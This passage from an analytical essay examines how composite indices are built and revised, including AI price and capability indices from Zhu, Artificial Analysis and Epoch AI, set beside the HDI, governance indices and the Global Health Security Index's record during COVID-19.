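In the current version, all of the 0.51 comes from rising capability. The average price of the models on sale didn't fall, but the models improved. A matched-model index doesn't capture this improvement because it tracks each model's own price and never compares a new model with the one it surpasses.

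Zhu dropped August 2026 because it was the only month with prices from live pages instead of archived ones. The two sources labelled models differently, so nearly all of July's listings seemed to disappear and nearly all of August's seemed new. Yet the 203 models Zhu could find in both months had a median price change of zero. Most of the difference between 0.73 and 0.51 therefore came from the change of source.

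The new figure is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the total fall, and the index didn't fall in the last seven months. Starting a month later lowers the rate to 0.43. Thirteen of Zhu's 15 planned specifications show a faster fall than matched models do, and the two exceptions cover only six months. So the direction is fairly well supported, but the size isn't.

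Other studies find much faster falls. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) report in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or 1.6 to 2.3 log points. They track the cost of a fixed level of performance, whereas Zhu averages over all the models on sale and gives a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one. A customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model will probably see price falls closer to theirs. In a check on 56 models in 2025, Zhu found that weighting by use increased the measured fall from 1.94 to 3.07 log points a year.

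Customers also care about the price of a finished task, which is the price per token times the number of tokens used. Reasoning models use many more tokens, and Zhu concluded in the first version of the paper that the price per task had stopped falling, but withdrew that conclusion in the current version. The current version's three estimates of the yearly change in price per task are rises of 0.31 and 0.79 log points and a fall of 0.48, and all three intervals include zero. Artificial Analysis had measured token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month.

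### Same ranks, different index

Zhu also checked the anchors for contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include a test's questions. The best check would compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication, because only the later ones could have trained on it. This was impossible for seven of the ten anchors because almost every model in the data was released after them. Zhu instead tested whether newer models scored differently on an anchor than their overall capability predicted. They did on six of the nine anchors with enough data, including GPQA Diamond and GSM8K. Contamination could explain this, but so could a change in what developers train their models to do.

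Zhu then estimated capability again without those six anchors. The new ranking of 496 models had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one. In the first version, the price index nevertheless fell 0.49 log points a year more slowly. In the current version, the effect depends on how Zhu treats errors in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of errors | Fall with all anchors | Fall without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
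|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 20 random draws of each model's capability (planned in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Treat the estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

A third treatment, which replaces each estimate with its expected true value, gives a difference of 0.40. The random draws add noise to capability, which weakens its measured relation to price and makes the premium look smaller. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right for these data.

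With 496 models, a correlation of 0.998 still allows a typical move of about nine places. But the index could change even if no model moved, because it depends on the distances between models. In this invented example, two scales put four models in the same order:

| Model | Year | Price | Capability, scale 1 | Capability, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | $2 | 1 | 2 |
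| C | 2 | $1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | $2 | 4 | 5 |

Average prices don't change, and average capability rises by 3 points on both scales. On scale 1, the price doubles with each point of capability, so the gain is worth three doublings and the price at constant capability falls by 88%. On scale 2, the price doubles with every two points, so the gain is worth one and a half doublings and the price at constant capability falls by only 65%.

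Much the same happened in Zhu's data. When the estimates were treated as exact, removing the anchors halved the premium but hardly changed the average gain in capability. The index changed because the gaps between models on sale at the same time grew relative to the gaps between generations. Stretching the whole scale evenly would not have changed the index, because the premium would have shrunk in proportion.

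A stable leaderboard is therefore poor evidence for claims that depend on the distances between scores, such as how fast capability is growing or whether growth has sped up.

Several of Zhu's other assumptions are open to doubt. List prices leave out discounts, and nobody outside the companies knows whether discounts have grown. The data can't show whether capability is one quantity or several. Zhu's capability estimates agreed well with the answers to individual questions on three of five benchmarks, and hardly at all on chess puzzles. Like Epoch, Zhu lowers perfect scores to 99.9%. Halving the 0.1% margin barely changed the result, but that is a mild test, and trying a 1% margin would have been more informative.

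### Harder tests instead of better products

In a capability index, the models stay fixed while the builders replace the tests, and a harder test is equivalent to an improved product. If the best score drops from 90% on the old test to 60% on the new one, the models haven't become worse, just as a higher price for a better phone isn't necessarily inflation. The builder has to separate the models' capability from the tests' difficulty.

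The counterpart of overlap pricing is to give both tests to the same models. Suppose that both tests have the same slope in Epoch's formula:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 69% |
| C | – | 60% |

Under the formula, the log-odds of a score, ln(s / (1 − s)), rise linearly with capability. A's log-odds are 1.39 on the old test and 0 on the new one, and B's are 2.20 and 0.80. Both drop by about 1.4, so the new test is about 1.4 units harder. C's 60% on the new test corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. Adding 1.4 gives about 1.8, so C would probably have scored about 86% on the old test.

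Running a fixed model on both tests is in one way more reliable than overlap pricing, because the index builder can observe the difference in the model's scores directly. A price gap between two products reflects the value of better quality only if buyers compare the products and sellers price them accordingly.

But the comparison is reliable only if the overlapping scores are. If a model got 98 out of 100 on the old test, one more correct answer would raise its log-odds by 0.7, half the difference in difficulty between the two tests. The builder should run both tests before the old one saturates. The IMF gives similar advice about products, because sellers often change prices in unusual ways when a product is about to disappear. Contamination also distorts the link. If A and B had seen the old questions in training, the new test would look harder than it is, and C's converted score would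 be too high.

Prices also reflect how much buyers value a new feature. When phones gained cameras, the price difference between phones with and without them showed roughly what a camera was worth. Test scores, however, don't show how much a new ability should count. If a new test covers week-long projects and the old one covered short questions, a model's two scores differ partly because the tests require different abilities, and the index builder has to decide whether the new test continues the old scale or starts another one.

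## What happens to past scores when an index is revised?

A new version of an index usually gives every subject a new score, so the builder has to decide what to do with the old scores. Statistics offices chain the new series to the old one. Other builders have recalculated past scores, started a new series, set every year's average to the same value, or kept all the old editions available.

### How country indices treat their past

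When UNDP revises the Human Development Index (HDI), it recalculates scores for earlier years with the new method. Norway ranked first in both the 2009 and the 2010 Human Development Report, but its HDI dropped from 0.971 to 0.938 because UNDP had switched to the geometric mean and replaced the education indicators. In the recalculated series, Norway was still improving. UNDP publishes a consistent series with its reports and warns readers not to compare values or ranks from different editions. This applies even when the formula stays the same, because other agencies keep revising the figures for schooling, income and life expectancy.

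UNDP can recalculate past scores because data on life expectancy in 1990 still exist. A benchmark from 2026 has no scores for models from 2023 unless somebody runs those models on it, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn them. Running every model on every new test is also expensive. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis spent about $10 per task to run Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting.

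Transparency International, a campaign group, replaced the method behind its Corruption Perceptions Index in 2012. The index combines surveys and expert ratings of corruption in the public sector. Until 2011 it ran from 0 to 10 and used countries' ranks in each source, so a country's score could change because other countries' ratings had changed. The new index runs from 0 to 100, and Transparency International tells readers not to compare its scores with earlier ones. New Zealand scored 9.5 in 2011, equivalent to 95 on a 100-point scale, and 90 in 2012. This apparent fall of five points could come entirely from the new method.

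The new method made later comparisons possible. If x is a country's rating in one source, and m and s are that source's average and standard deviation in 2012, the rescaled rating is:

45 + 20 × (x − m) / s

Because m and s stay at their 2012 values, the world average can rise or fall in later years. When Transparency International adopted this scale, its new scores could not be compared with its older ones, but it has been able to keep the same scale since.

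The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators cover matters such as the rule of law and the control of corruption. In editions up to 2024, each indicator had a world average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every year. If only three countries were scored, and their raw scores rose from 40, 50 and 60 to 60, 70 and 80, their published scores would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both years. The scores can therefore show whether a country has gained on others, but not whether governance has improved worldwide. Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay, who created the indicators, defended this scaling by pointing out that the underlying sources showed little sign of a global trend.

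That defence wouldn't work for AI, where the trend is what many readers most want to know.

The Penn World Table, a dataset of countries' incomes and output, keeps its old editions available. Each edition, or vintage, contains new estimates for past years as well as recent ones. *Is Newer Better?*, by the economist Simon Johnson and three colleagues, compared vintages and found that growth estimates for the same country and years could differ substantially, although the underlying data and methods were very similar. The differences were larger for small countries, for annual figures, and for years far from the one in which researchers collected the international price data. The results of published studies of long-run growth mostly held when a different vintage was used, while those of studies based on annual data were less robust.

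Keeping vintages lets economists repeat an old study with its original data, then find out whether a new result comes from the new data or from a different analysis, though it doesn't show which vintage is right.

### Nine versions in eleven months

Artificial Analysis has mostly started afresh, and far more often than Transparency International. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions from January to November 2026:

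| Version | Start | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Three tests replaced; four categories with equal weights |
| 4.1 | June | Three tests upgraded and one removed; more weight on tasks that take many steps |
| 4.1.1 | August | New AI models to grade answers |
| 4.2 | September | Two tests added, including AA-Briefcase; GPQA Diamond removed |
| 4.3 | September | Two tests replaced |
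| 4.3.1 | September | New AI judges for head-to-head comparisons |
| 4.3.2 | September | New way of calculating Elo ratings |
| 5.0 | October | Two tests added, three upgraded and three removed; new weights |
| 5.0.1 | November | More robust grading of the physics test |

Version 5.0 includes none of the ten tests from version 4.0 in their original form. Some earlier versions were even shorter-lived, and version 2.1 lasted one day in August 2025.

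Several of these revisions changed the grading but not the questions. Artificial Analysis raised the time limit on SciCode, a coding test, from 60 to 300 seconds because the old limit was failing programs that were correct but slow. It then regraded the test, as it did with the physics test in November. It has also had to replace AI graders because Google was retiring them, so an index builder can't always keep the grading fixed.

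The main reason for replacing tests is that they quickly become too easy. CritPt, the physics test, joined the index in January, when VentureBeat reported that the best model scored 11.5%. By October, seven leading models had solved 30 of the 70 questions in a revised edition on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis kept only the other 40. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the authors had revised the questions and models could now run code, but the original test would probably also have become too easy before long.

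Starting afresh makes the headline score useless for measuring progress across versions. Under version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shared first place with 73, according to the news site Aigazine. A chart in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows GPT-5.2 leading version 4.0, which arrived in January, with 51. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5.0 with 58. The top score was 15 points lower than ten months earlier, although the models were much better.

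### Did open models fall behind?

A revision can also change the gaps between models' scores. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was 3 points behind the best closed one in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5.0. Most of this change probably comes from the tests, though readers might conclude that open models had suddenly lost ground.

Version 5.0 added two tests to the index, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, each with a weight of 15%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model overall, scored 34%. This adds 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 points to the gap. On FrontierCode, Claude scored 46% and no open model scored above 28%, which adds at least 2.7 points. These two tests therefore account for more than half of the 12 points.

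The new version also spread scores further apart. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 points in version 4.3 to 20 in version 5.0. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it grew from 20 to 29. Each comparison involves one model, so competition between developers can't explain the increase. If the open–closed gap had grown by the same proportions, it would have gone from 3 points to between 4 and 6. The rest of the gap's growth probably reflects abilities that the old tests missed, or open models that had been tuned to the old tests.

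It also matters which models count as open. Kimi's developer hadn't yet released the weights of K3.1 Pro in October. Among models that people could download, the best scored 32, 26 points behind Claude. Judging whether open models are catching up requires one definition of "open" as well as one set of tests.

### Why one link factor is not enough

Models that are run on both versions of an index can give different factors for converting scores between them. Suppose model A falls from 69 to 35 between versions and model B falls from 60 to 25. A's factor is 69 / 35 = 1.97, and B's is 60 / 25 = 2.4. A new model that scores 50 on the new version would have an old score of 99 by A's factor and 120 by B's, which is above the scale's maximum of 100.

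Subtracting works better here. A lost 34 points and B lost 35, so the new model would have scored 84 or 85 on the old version. But if it scored 70 on the new version, this method would give it 104 or 105 on the old one.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index's switch from version 4.0 to 4.1 is an example. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a Chinese copy of the leaderboard, lists the version 4.0 scores from 31 May. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the version 4.1 scores on 16 June.

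| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Factor | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | 1.09 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | 1.09 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | 1.24 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | 1.26 | 11 |

The four models rank in the same order in both versions, but two of them lost more than twice as many points as the other two. A builder who had linked the versions through Claude and GPT-5.5 alone would have found a consistent factor of 1.09. Multiplying Kimi's new score of 43 by that factor gives 47, but its old score was 54.

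Converting to log-odds is a third option. The builder adds the same amount to every model's log-odds, which can never produce a score above 100. The next table converts a score of 50 on the new version into an old score by each method:

| Method | Invented case, through A or B | Real case, through Claude Opus 4.8 or Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 99 or 120 | 54 or 63 |
| Add | 84 or 85 | 55 or 61 |
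| Shift log-odds | 81 or 82 | 55 or 61 |

Using log-odds solves the problem in the invented case but leaves a disagreement of about six points in the real one, because the revision wasn't equally hard on every model. A straight line (old score = 34 + 0.48 × new score) fits all four real models to within a point. However, it would give an old score of 34 to a model that got nothing right on the new version, so it is safe to use only for models similar to those used to fit it.

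The uneven losses have at least two possible explanations. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, an instruction-following test, because it no longer separated the leading models. Replacing a saturated test with one that separates models well widens the gaps even if all the tests measure the same ability. But the new version also gave more weight to long, multi-step tasks, and Claude and GPT-5.5 may be better at those.

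### Separating difficulty from capability

A latent-variable index can deal with the first of these explanations. Because it estimates each test's slope as well as its difficulty, a test that separates models sharply doesn't by itself exaggerate the differences between them. The index can deal with the second explanation only if it allows for several abilities. It also assigns each test the same difficulty for every model, so if the questions leak and the test becomes easier for later models, the index counts their higher scores as capability.

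Artificial Analysis adopted this approach for its Progress Index, which it launched alongside version 5.0 in October. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* defines the index in one line as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. The company uses it to chart progress over time and to track how the cost of a given level of capability changes. It still uses the Intelligence Index to compare current models.

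This division makes sense because an index of current models should contain the tasks that matter now, even if its new scores can't be compared with earlier ones, whereas an index of progress should keep its scale. The Penn World Table similarly has separate measures of output for comparing countries at one time and for comparing growth over time. But the Progress Index's one-line definition doesn't identify the models or tests that fix its scale, so readers can't tell whether a model's past score may change.

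### Epoch's two fixed points

Epoch AI does explain how it fixes its scale. It first estimates every model's capability, C, on a raw scale. It then converts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Every new set of data leads to a new fit of all the models together. The two anchor models keep their scores by definition, but any other model can move. In this invented example, new results raise only GPT-5's raw capability:

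| Model | Raw before | ECI before | Raw after | ECI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | −1.0 | 110 | −1.0 | 111.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 130 | 1.0 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 3.0 | 150 | 3.2 | 150 |
| Newer model | 5.0 | 170 | 5.0 | 166.4 |

GPT-5 is the only model whose estimate improved, yet its ECI stays the same because it is an anchor, while the newer model loses 3.6 points. One point on the scale is one-twentieth of the distance between the anchors, so when that distance grows, every other gap shrinks in points. Epoch AI notes that the anchors therefore have no uncertainty, and that the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. Changes in the distance between the anchors have a larger effect on frontier scores as the frontier moves away from the anchors. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a 5% increase in the raw distance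 between the anchors would lower its score by about 2 points.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the shifts from refitting as slight and mentions that the two anchor values may themselves be revisited. Some scores have moved quite a lot. The next table compares an early fit, which covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks and which Epoch AI used to explain the scale, with the scores that Epoch AI used for its trend analysis on 1 September 2026:

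| Model | Early fit | September 2026 | 90% interval, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99.9 | 93.9 | 81.4–102.4 |
| Falcon-180B | 114.0 | 111.7 | 103.6–118.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 130.0 | fixed |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | 137.4–142.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.0 | fixed |

GPT-4's score hardly changed. Vicuna-13B, an early open model, lost 6 points, but its new interval is wide enough to include the old score. Kimi K2 rose 5.7 points, and its old score lies outside its new interval. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Kimi K2's rise equals about five months of progress.

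Factors other than refitting may also have changed the scores. Epoch added benchmarks and results between the two dates. It also stopped scoring each setting of a model separately and began using the model's best result across settings, as Aigazine reported. This rule would tend to raise the scores of models that Epoch had tested at several settings. It probably explains little of Vicuna-13B's fall.

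### Which conclusions survive a revision?

Epoch compares a rate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) with 6 points a year before them. Choosing other values for the anchors would multiply both rates by the same number, so the conclusion that progress more than doubled in speed would still hold.

A new fit could affect the comparison of rates by changing the distances between older models' scores. Suppose GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its interval, 120.8 instead of 126.2. The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the first and last models in the slower trend, would then be about 8.6 points a year instead of 5.8. The later rate would still be well above that, so the finding that the rate increased looks fairly secure, but the claim that it "more than doubled" depends on the old scores.

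Comparing figures from different editions is riskier. Epoch's September trend line put the frontier at about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Epoch switched to its Bayesian method in early November, and Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, about 6 points above the line. A reader can't tell from the forecast and the score alone how much of the apparent five months of extra progress came from the model and how much from the new method. Epoch offers the September data for download, so the reader can compare the older models' scores under both methods.

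Epoch AI handles revisions of individual tests well. Its *Included benchmarks* lists the old and new editions of FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, as separate benchmarks, so the fit can estimate how much harder or easier the new edition is. If Epoch had merged them, it would have treated any difference in difficulty as a change in the models.

### A history frozen by design

In August 2026, a blogger called datamager tried to rebuild Artificial Analysis's past scores as one continuous series. The top score had fallen from 69 to 61 in a year, although the frontier had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. Artificial Analysis no longer displayed its old leaderboards, so datamager recovered four versions from the Internet Archive.

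The method is adapted from school examinations, which repeat some old questions in each new paper to keep the scale constant. Test questions can leak to AI developers, so datamager used models as the fixed points instead. Once a model enters the series, its score never changes. Models with known scores determine the difficulty of each new test, and those tests then determine the scores of new models. The scale sets o1, a model from December 2024, at 1200 and has no maximum. GPT-5 scored 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1900, so the series shows clear progress where the published index shows a decline.

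According to datamager, adding new benchmarks changed the old scores by exactly zero, while one version change moved the published Artificial Analysis scores by about 30% on average. The method doesn't allow old scores to change, so the zero isn't evidence that they are accurate. If leaked questions have made an old model's score 40 points too high, any test calibrated on that model carries the error into new models' scores. Epoch could correct such an error in its next fit, but a frozen series keeps it.

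Using many models for each link reduces random errors, but not the error that arises when all of them were trained on the same leaked questions. Errors also build up from one link to the next, much as chain drift does in price indices. If each link added an independent error of 10 points, the typical error after nine links would be 10 × √9 = 30 points.

As a better check, datamager retested some of the old models on a new set of tests, and their scores changed by no more than about 1%. This is encouraging, but the agreement may be partly circular. If those same models had been used to set the new tests' difficulties, their new scores would roughly match the old ones on average. Outsiders couldn't check this in August because datamager hadn't released the code.

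The blogger also predicted how long each test would remain useful. He or she considered GPQA Diamond no longer useful, and Artificial Analysis dropped it in September. The blogger expected SciCode and a banking test to last beyond 2028, but Artificial Analysis had dropped both by the end of October. Builders replace tests for reasons other than saturation, so they can't use a forecast of saturation to predict the next break in the series.

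Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating that counts toward a model's total in its index. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of AI models, notes that the rating on the test's own page can change later. Freezing keeps the published totals stable, but someone who recalculates a total from the current figures may get a slightly different result from the official one.

### Making revisions easier to follow

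Builders of AI indices could arrange an overlap more easily than statistics offices can. A model's answers don't depend on the season, so a builder can run both versions on the same models within a few days. The models should include weak and strong ones from several developers, run at the same settings in both versions, because a link based on two similar leading models can look much more reliable than it is. The builder also has to run the models while they are still available. Claude Fable 5, which topped version 4.1 with a score of 60, was already unavailable when Artificial Analysis announced that version.

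The builder can then publish both scores for every model in the overlap. Artificial Analysis did part of this when it revised its test of factual knowledge, reporting that scores fell by 2 points on average, with a median change of 0.6. The gap between the average and the median suggests that a few models lost much more than the rest, but only a full table would show which ones. Such a table would also let readers separate changes in the tests from changes in the models, as with the gap between open and closed models in version 5.0.

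Old editions of an index should stay online with their version numbers, component scores, weights and grading rules, so that readers don't need an outside archive to find out what the index showed a year ago. This is useful even for an index published as a single paper. The first version of Zhu's price index for AI is still available, so readers can compare it with the current one and see how much a single month of data changed the result.

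Advance notice would give users time to prepare for a break. Before the ONS switched to supermarket data, it announced the change and the small effect on past inflation. By contrast, FrontierCode 2.0 came out on the same day as version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index and immediately supplied 15% of every model's score. A month's notice, with trial results under the new version, would have let users see how the test behaved before it affected the ranking. The builder could give that notice without revealing any questions.

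## Does an index measure what its name claims?

An index can have a consistent history and still measure the wrong thing. Names such as "human development", "health security" and "intelligence" refer to broad concepts, but each index averages only what could be measured. How to check whether an index fits its name depends on whether its components define the concept or result from it.

### Definitions and symptoms

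The components of a formative index define the concept it measures, while those of a reflective index are caused by something else, as fever and coughing are caused by flu. Every latent-variable index is reflective.

High correlation between components is good news for a reflective index and bad news for a formative one. Suppose n components have equal spreads and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. If a single underlying quantity causes all the correlation, it explains nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) of the variance of their average, and the rest is noise. Any one component predicts (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n of that variance by itself. With three components, this gives:

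| Correlation between components | Variance the underlying quantity explains | Variance one component predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 87% |

As the correlation between the components rises, their average becomes a better measure of the underlying quantity. But any one component would then give much the same ranking, even if the builder meant the three to represent separate parts of a concept.

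The HDI is mostly formative. In 1990 UNDP described human development as enlarging people's choices, above all to live a long and healthy life, to be educated and to have a decent standard of living. A country where people live long but earn little has one part of human development and lacks another, so the two figures don't conflict.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a reflective index, built on the assumption that a single ability explains the scores, and Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is harder to classify. The company builds it like a formative index, by choosing the kinds of work and their weights, but the word "intelligence" suggests a single ability behind all the scores. Readers can safely read the index as average performance on the listed tests. Reading it as general ability requires the same assumption Epoch makes, but the index lacks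 Epoch's statistical model.

The distinction also matters for weights. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, points out that principal components analysis and similar methods make sense only if all the components are proxies for one hidden quantity. The Worldwide Governance Indicators use a method of this kind, which treats sources that agree as more informative and assumes that errors in different sources are unrelated. If two groups of experts rely on the same mistaken news reports, the method treats their agreement as evidence that both are informative. Leaked questions in two AI benchmarks could distort a capability index in the same way.

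A strong correlation between benchmarks doesn't prove that a single ability causes it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. There may be a general capability, or developers may work on many domains for every release, for instance by buying training data for each domain. In the second case, the index would be a poor guide to performance on tasks that developers had neglected. Epoch reports some evidence of a general capability. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game on which their developers probably didn't train them, and they do nearly as well on a large programming test in rare programming languages as in common ones. But this evidence comes from games and code, and Epoch is less sure how far the improvement extends to work that is harder to check.

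### Does the HDI add anything to income?

In 1991, Mark McGillivray compared the first edition of the Human Development Index (HDI) with the logarithm of national income per head in 119 countries. The correlation was 0.859 between the values and 0.889 between the rankings. He concluded that, for many groups of countries, the HDI provided little information beyond income per head.

Some correlation between the HDI and income is inevitable because income is part of the index, but *Composite Indices of Human Well-being* (McGillivray and Noorbakhsh, 2004) reports that this isn't the main reason they correlate. When McGillivray and Howard White removed a component from the index, that component still correlated very highly with the rest. They also tested whether the HDI's correlation with income was significantly below 0.90 or 0.70, and judged the 1990 and 1991 editions redundant by both standards.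 McGillivray and Noorbakhsh concede that these thresholds are arbitrary.

"Redundant" seems too strong. With 119 countries, a rank correlation of 0.889 means the two rankings typically differ by about 16 places. Sri Lanka, for example, was long known for having much higher life expectancy and literacy than other countries with similar incomes. An index that departs from income in such cases, even if they are fairly rare, does what its builders intended.

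The correlations are also much weaker among countries at a similar level of development. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh calculated them for the 2002 HDI:

| Countries | Life expectancy and education | Life expectancy and income | Education and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| High HDI | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Medium HDI | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Low HDI | 0.06 | 0.39 | −0.04 |

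Part of this drop occurs because countries with similar HDIs have similar totals, so one that is ahead on income tends to be behind on something else. But governments usually want to compare themselves with similar countries, and for that purpose income is a poor substitute for the other components. McGillivray and White (1993), in *Measuring development?*, likewise found that the HDI's contribution differed markedly between groups of countries.

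High correlations also make the HDI insensitive to its weights. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh tried 11 arbitrary sets of weights, some of which gave one component no weight, and every resulting index correlated at 0.95 or higher with the official one. Cahill (2005), in *Is the Human Development Index Redundant?*, observes that people can read such results as evidence that the HDI is robust or that it is largely redundant. An index builder who cites a high correlation as proof of robustness should therefore expect that it may also be read as a sign of redundancy.

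Defenders of the HDI reply that its main purpose is advocacy, so its correlation with income matters much less if it draws attention to health and schooling. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh accept this argument, though it defends the index as advocacy rather than as measurement. McGillivray's later *Measuring Non-Economic Well-Being Achievement* offers a more useful response. It takes several measures of well-being that exclude income, removes the variation that income predicts, and studies what is left.

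For a capability index, the equivalent of income is probably a model's release date, so the most informative scores are those of models well above or below the trend for their date.

### Ravallion's case against mashup indices

Ravallion calls a composite a "mashup index" if the available data are the only limit on its producer's choice of components and weights. GDP is a composite too, but economic theory and market prices determine much of its design. Ravallion's criticism has four parts.

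The concept an index claims to measure is often unclear. In 2010 *Newsweek* ranked the "World's Best Countries" and put Finland first. Ravallion, an Australian, was unsure what Australia's fourth place meant. Without a definition of "best", nobody can judge whether *Newsweek* chose the right components.

The trade-offs implied by an index's weights are often hidden, and people might reject them if they saw them. The Multidimensional Poverty Index gives health, education and living standards a third of the weight each. Child mortality is one of two health components, so it has a weight of 1/6, while each of the six living-standard components has a weight of 1/18. A child's death therefore counts as much as a dirt floor, cooking with wood and a lack of basic household goods combined.

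Builders also disclose too little about robustness, and the usual check, the correlation between versions of an index, can miss important differences. The World Bank rates the policies of poor countries in four areas and allocates cheap loans using an index that puts most of the weight on governance. Ravallion found a correlation of 0.96 between a version of this index and one with equal weights, yet switching between the two would change the allocation by at least 20% for 31 of the 77 countries. The changes are this large because a country's allocation per head rises with roughly the fifth power of its score, so a 4% higher score brings about 22% more money.

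Policy-makers often need the components more than the total. Suppose one district has low incomes but good clinics, and another has decent incomes but no clinics. They could have the same poverty score, so the government couldn't tell from the score where to send cash and where to build a clinic.

Rodríguez had already denied that the HDI puts a value on lives. In a reply to the complaint about trade-offs, he, Jeni Klugman and Hyung-Jin Choi added that no government tries to maximise the HDI alone, so its trade-offs don't represent values. Ravallion answered that an index attaches a relative value to each component whether or not anybody maximises the index. He is right, because those relative values determine which of two countries ranks higher.

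Ravallion would keep mashup indices, but with clearer warnings, more modest claims and broad groups of countries instead of exact ranks. He also suggests using outcomes to set weights. The World Bank's Doing Business index, for example, rested on the belief that heavy regulation holds back investment and growth, so its weights could come from a regression that estimates how much each kind of regulation affects them.

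AI capability indices fit Ravallion's definition fairly well because they have no market prices to guide their weights. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, so its trade-offs aren't hidden. But neither published weights nor a high correlation with other indices shows that the scores predict anything outside the tests.

### The Global Health Security Index

COVID-19 put the Global Health Security (GHS) Index to a test that few composite indicators face. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, developed the index with Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit, and they published it in late 2019, just before the virus spread around the world. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The average score was about 40. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

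Within months, the United States and the United Kingdom had some of the highest death tolls in the world. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 OECD countries by their average rank on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th, while New Zealand, joint 35th in the world on the GHS Index, came first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.41, so countries the index rated as better prepared tended to do worse.

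The yardstick was itself a rough composite. It included recovery rates of 124% for New Zealand and 0.39% for Norway, neither of which is plausible. Abbey and colleagues acknowledged that this measure depended heavily on when each country's outbreak began.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found that countries with higher GHS scores had more deaths per million up to 1 July, with a correlation of 0.31. In a regression, the score was not a significant predictor of deaths, but each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with a 10% higher death rate. The risk of importing the virus from China explained most of the differences in how quickly 26 countries found their first case, and the GHS score explained little of the rest.

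These early studies had two serious problems. Rich countries tend to have high GHS scores and old populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people. Well-prepared countries also test more and record deaths better, so their official figures are more complete. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for these problems one at a time. The table compares death rates 300 days after each country's first case, with income held constant:

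| Measure of deaths | Death rate ratio for a 10% higher GHS score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Also adjusted for age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

The corrections turn a slightly higher death rate into one that is 10% lower, although the last interval only just excludes a higher rate.

The correlation between Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores and death rates also depended on when it was measured. Across the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, it was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and had reached −0.55 by July 2021 (Goldschmidt, 2022, *The Global Health Security Index*).

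The largest of these studies is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, who covered 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which don't depend on COVID-19 tests. They then divided each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

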